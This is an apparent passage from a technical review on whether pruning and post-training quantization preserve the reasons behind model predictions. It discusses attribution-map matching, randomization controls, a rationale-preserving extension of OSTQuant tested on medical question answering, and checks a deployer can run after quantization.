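A compressed network trained to reproduce the original's attribution map may still lose the reason behind the prediction. For example, the bicycle network described earlier relies on whichever wheel gives the stronger signal, in this case the front one. If compression destroys its ability to recognise the rear wheel, the label and confidence stay the same and integrated gradients still attributes the prediction entirely to the front wheel, so the penalty for mismatched maps is zero. But the compressed network would fail on a photograph with the front wheel hidden, where the original would succeed.

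A low penalty is not even strong evidence that the maps agree, because smooth maps can keep a high cosine similarity after the weights are randomized. In Angelakis's randomization test, Grad-CAM maps from before and after randomization had a cosine similarity of 0.919, almost the same as Park and colleagues achieved for their pruned VGG16. A cosine of 0.92 therefore needs to be compared with the result for a randomized copy of the same network before anyone relies on it. The two studies used different networks and images, so the match doesn't mean that Park and colleagues' maps were no better than random.

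Park and colleagues warn that their own method could create "a false sense of security". Their example is a health monitor that wrongly reports that someone is healthy and gives a convincing explanation. Matching the original model's maps would not correct this error if the original made it too.

One safeguard is to train with one kind of evidence and test with another. For example, a network trained to match the original's Grad-CAM maps could be tested by hiding parts of the image, including parts that the original's map did not highlight. If the network had stopped using the rear wheel, hiding the front wheel would reveal this.

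### Keeping reasons within PTQ

In *When Quantization Preserves Accuracy but Not Evidence*, Kim, Kim and Goebel (2026) changed the PTQ objective itself to preserve language models' explanations. They know of no earlier work that does this. They studied models that answer multiple-choice medical questions and then write a rationale. In one case, the original and quantized models chose the same treatment for a cancer patient's nerve pain, but the quantized model's rationale added the unsupported claim that the patient's earlier medication might have contributed to the pain.

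Kim and colleagues' method builds on OSTQuant, which transforms a model's weights and activations so that rounding introduces less error. OSTQuant chooses the transformations by comparing the model's next-token probabilities with and without rounding on calibration text. Kim and colleagues found that most of the measured difference came from generic wording. Clinical details made up 22.2% of the tokens in the original model's rationales but only 15.6% of the difference.

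They therefore run the calibration twice. After the first run, they collect rationales from the original model for the calibration questions that it answers correctly. Another language model proposes phrases that might support the answer. A phrase counts as evidence if supplying it or removing it changes the original model's preference for that answer strongly enough, and the researchers note which phrases lose some of this effect after quantization. The second run then minimizes

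$$L = L_{\text{OST}} + \lambda\,(L_{\text{rat}} + L_{\text{rec}})$$

$L_{\text{OST}}$ is OSTQuant's own loss. $L_{\text{rat}}$ compares the next-token probabilities on the weakened phrases, and $L_{\text{rec}}$ compares the probabilities of the answers when the prompt includes a piece of evidence. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.1. The procedure uses 128 calibration examples, and the resulting model is no larger or slower than OSTQuant's.

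They tested it on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, with weights, activations and the stored results for earlier tokens all at 4 bits. These are the averages on MedExpQA, the dataset where OSTQuant did the most damage:

| | Original | OSTQuant | With the added losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 31.8% | 36.8% | 31.5% |
| Same answer as the original | 100% | 48.7% | 79.5% |
| Model recovers its own answer from its rationale | 90.4% | 56.5% | 88.5% |

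On the other two datasets, OSTQuant did much less damage, and the added losses brought only small improvements. For one of the models, the choice of evidence also made little difference. The share of recovered answers rose from 49.1% to 99.2% with the selected phrases and to 97.9% with phrases chosen at random, so most of the gain came from calibrating on the original model's rationales, whichever phrases were used.

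A more direct measure is the share of the original model's clinical claims that the rationales kept on questions where every version gave the same answer. The added losses raised this share by 5.3 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 9.2). A language model judged the claims, and it agreed with human raters on 81% of a small sample.

None of these measures tests whether a rationale describes how the model chose its answer. The models wrote their rationales after choosing, so a rationale can support an answer well without having influenced it.

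Treating the original model as the standard can also lower accuracy. In the first row of the table, OSTQuant gave more correct answers than the original, and restoring the original's behaviour removed that gain. The gain may be chance, since the test appears, from the percentages, to have had only 125 questions. If it is real, a hospital would have to decide whether it wanted the original model's reasons or more correct answers.

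### Re-checking after quantization

No equivalent method for attribution maps has published results, so anyone using PTQ on an image classifier mainly has to check the finished model. Rabbi and colleagues recommend validating MobileNetV2's explanations after quantization and keeping EfficientNet-B0 at full precision where explanations are essential. Results vary so much between studies and training runs that it would be safer to check every network, using repeated explanations and a randomized copy of the network as controls.

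The lender could run both models on a few thousand past refusals, list the main reasons each model gives, and count how often the lists differ. It could then find the smallest change to each application that would have reversed the original model's refusal, and check whether the same change reverses the quantized model's. Both tests measure things that matter to applicants, so the results are easier to judge than a correlation between maps.

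PTQ is quick enough to repeat, so a deployer can make several versions with different calibration data, rounding methods or precisions for the early layers, discard any that lose too much accuracy, and choose the one whose reasons changed least. The final check should use inputs that were not used to choose the version, because the best of several noisy scores usually overstates how well that version preserves the reasons. If every version fails, the remaining options are more bits, retraining or a different network.
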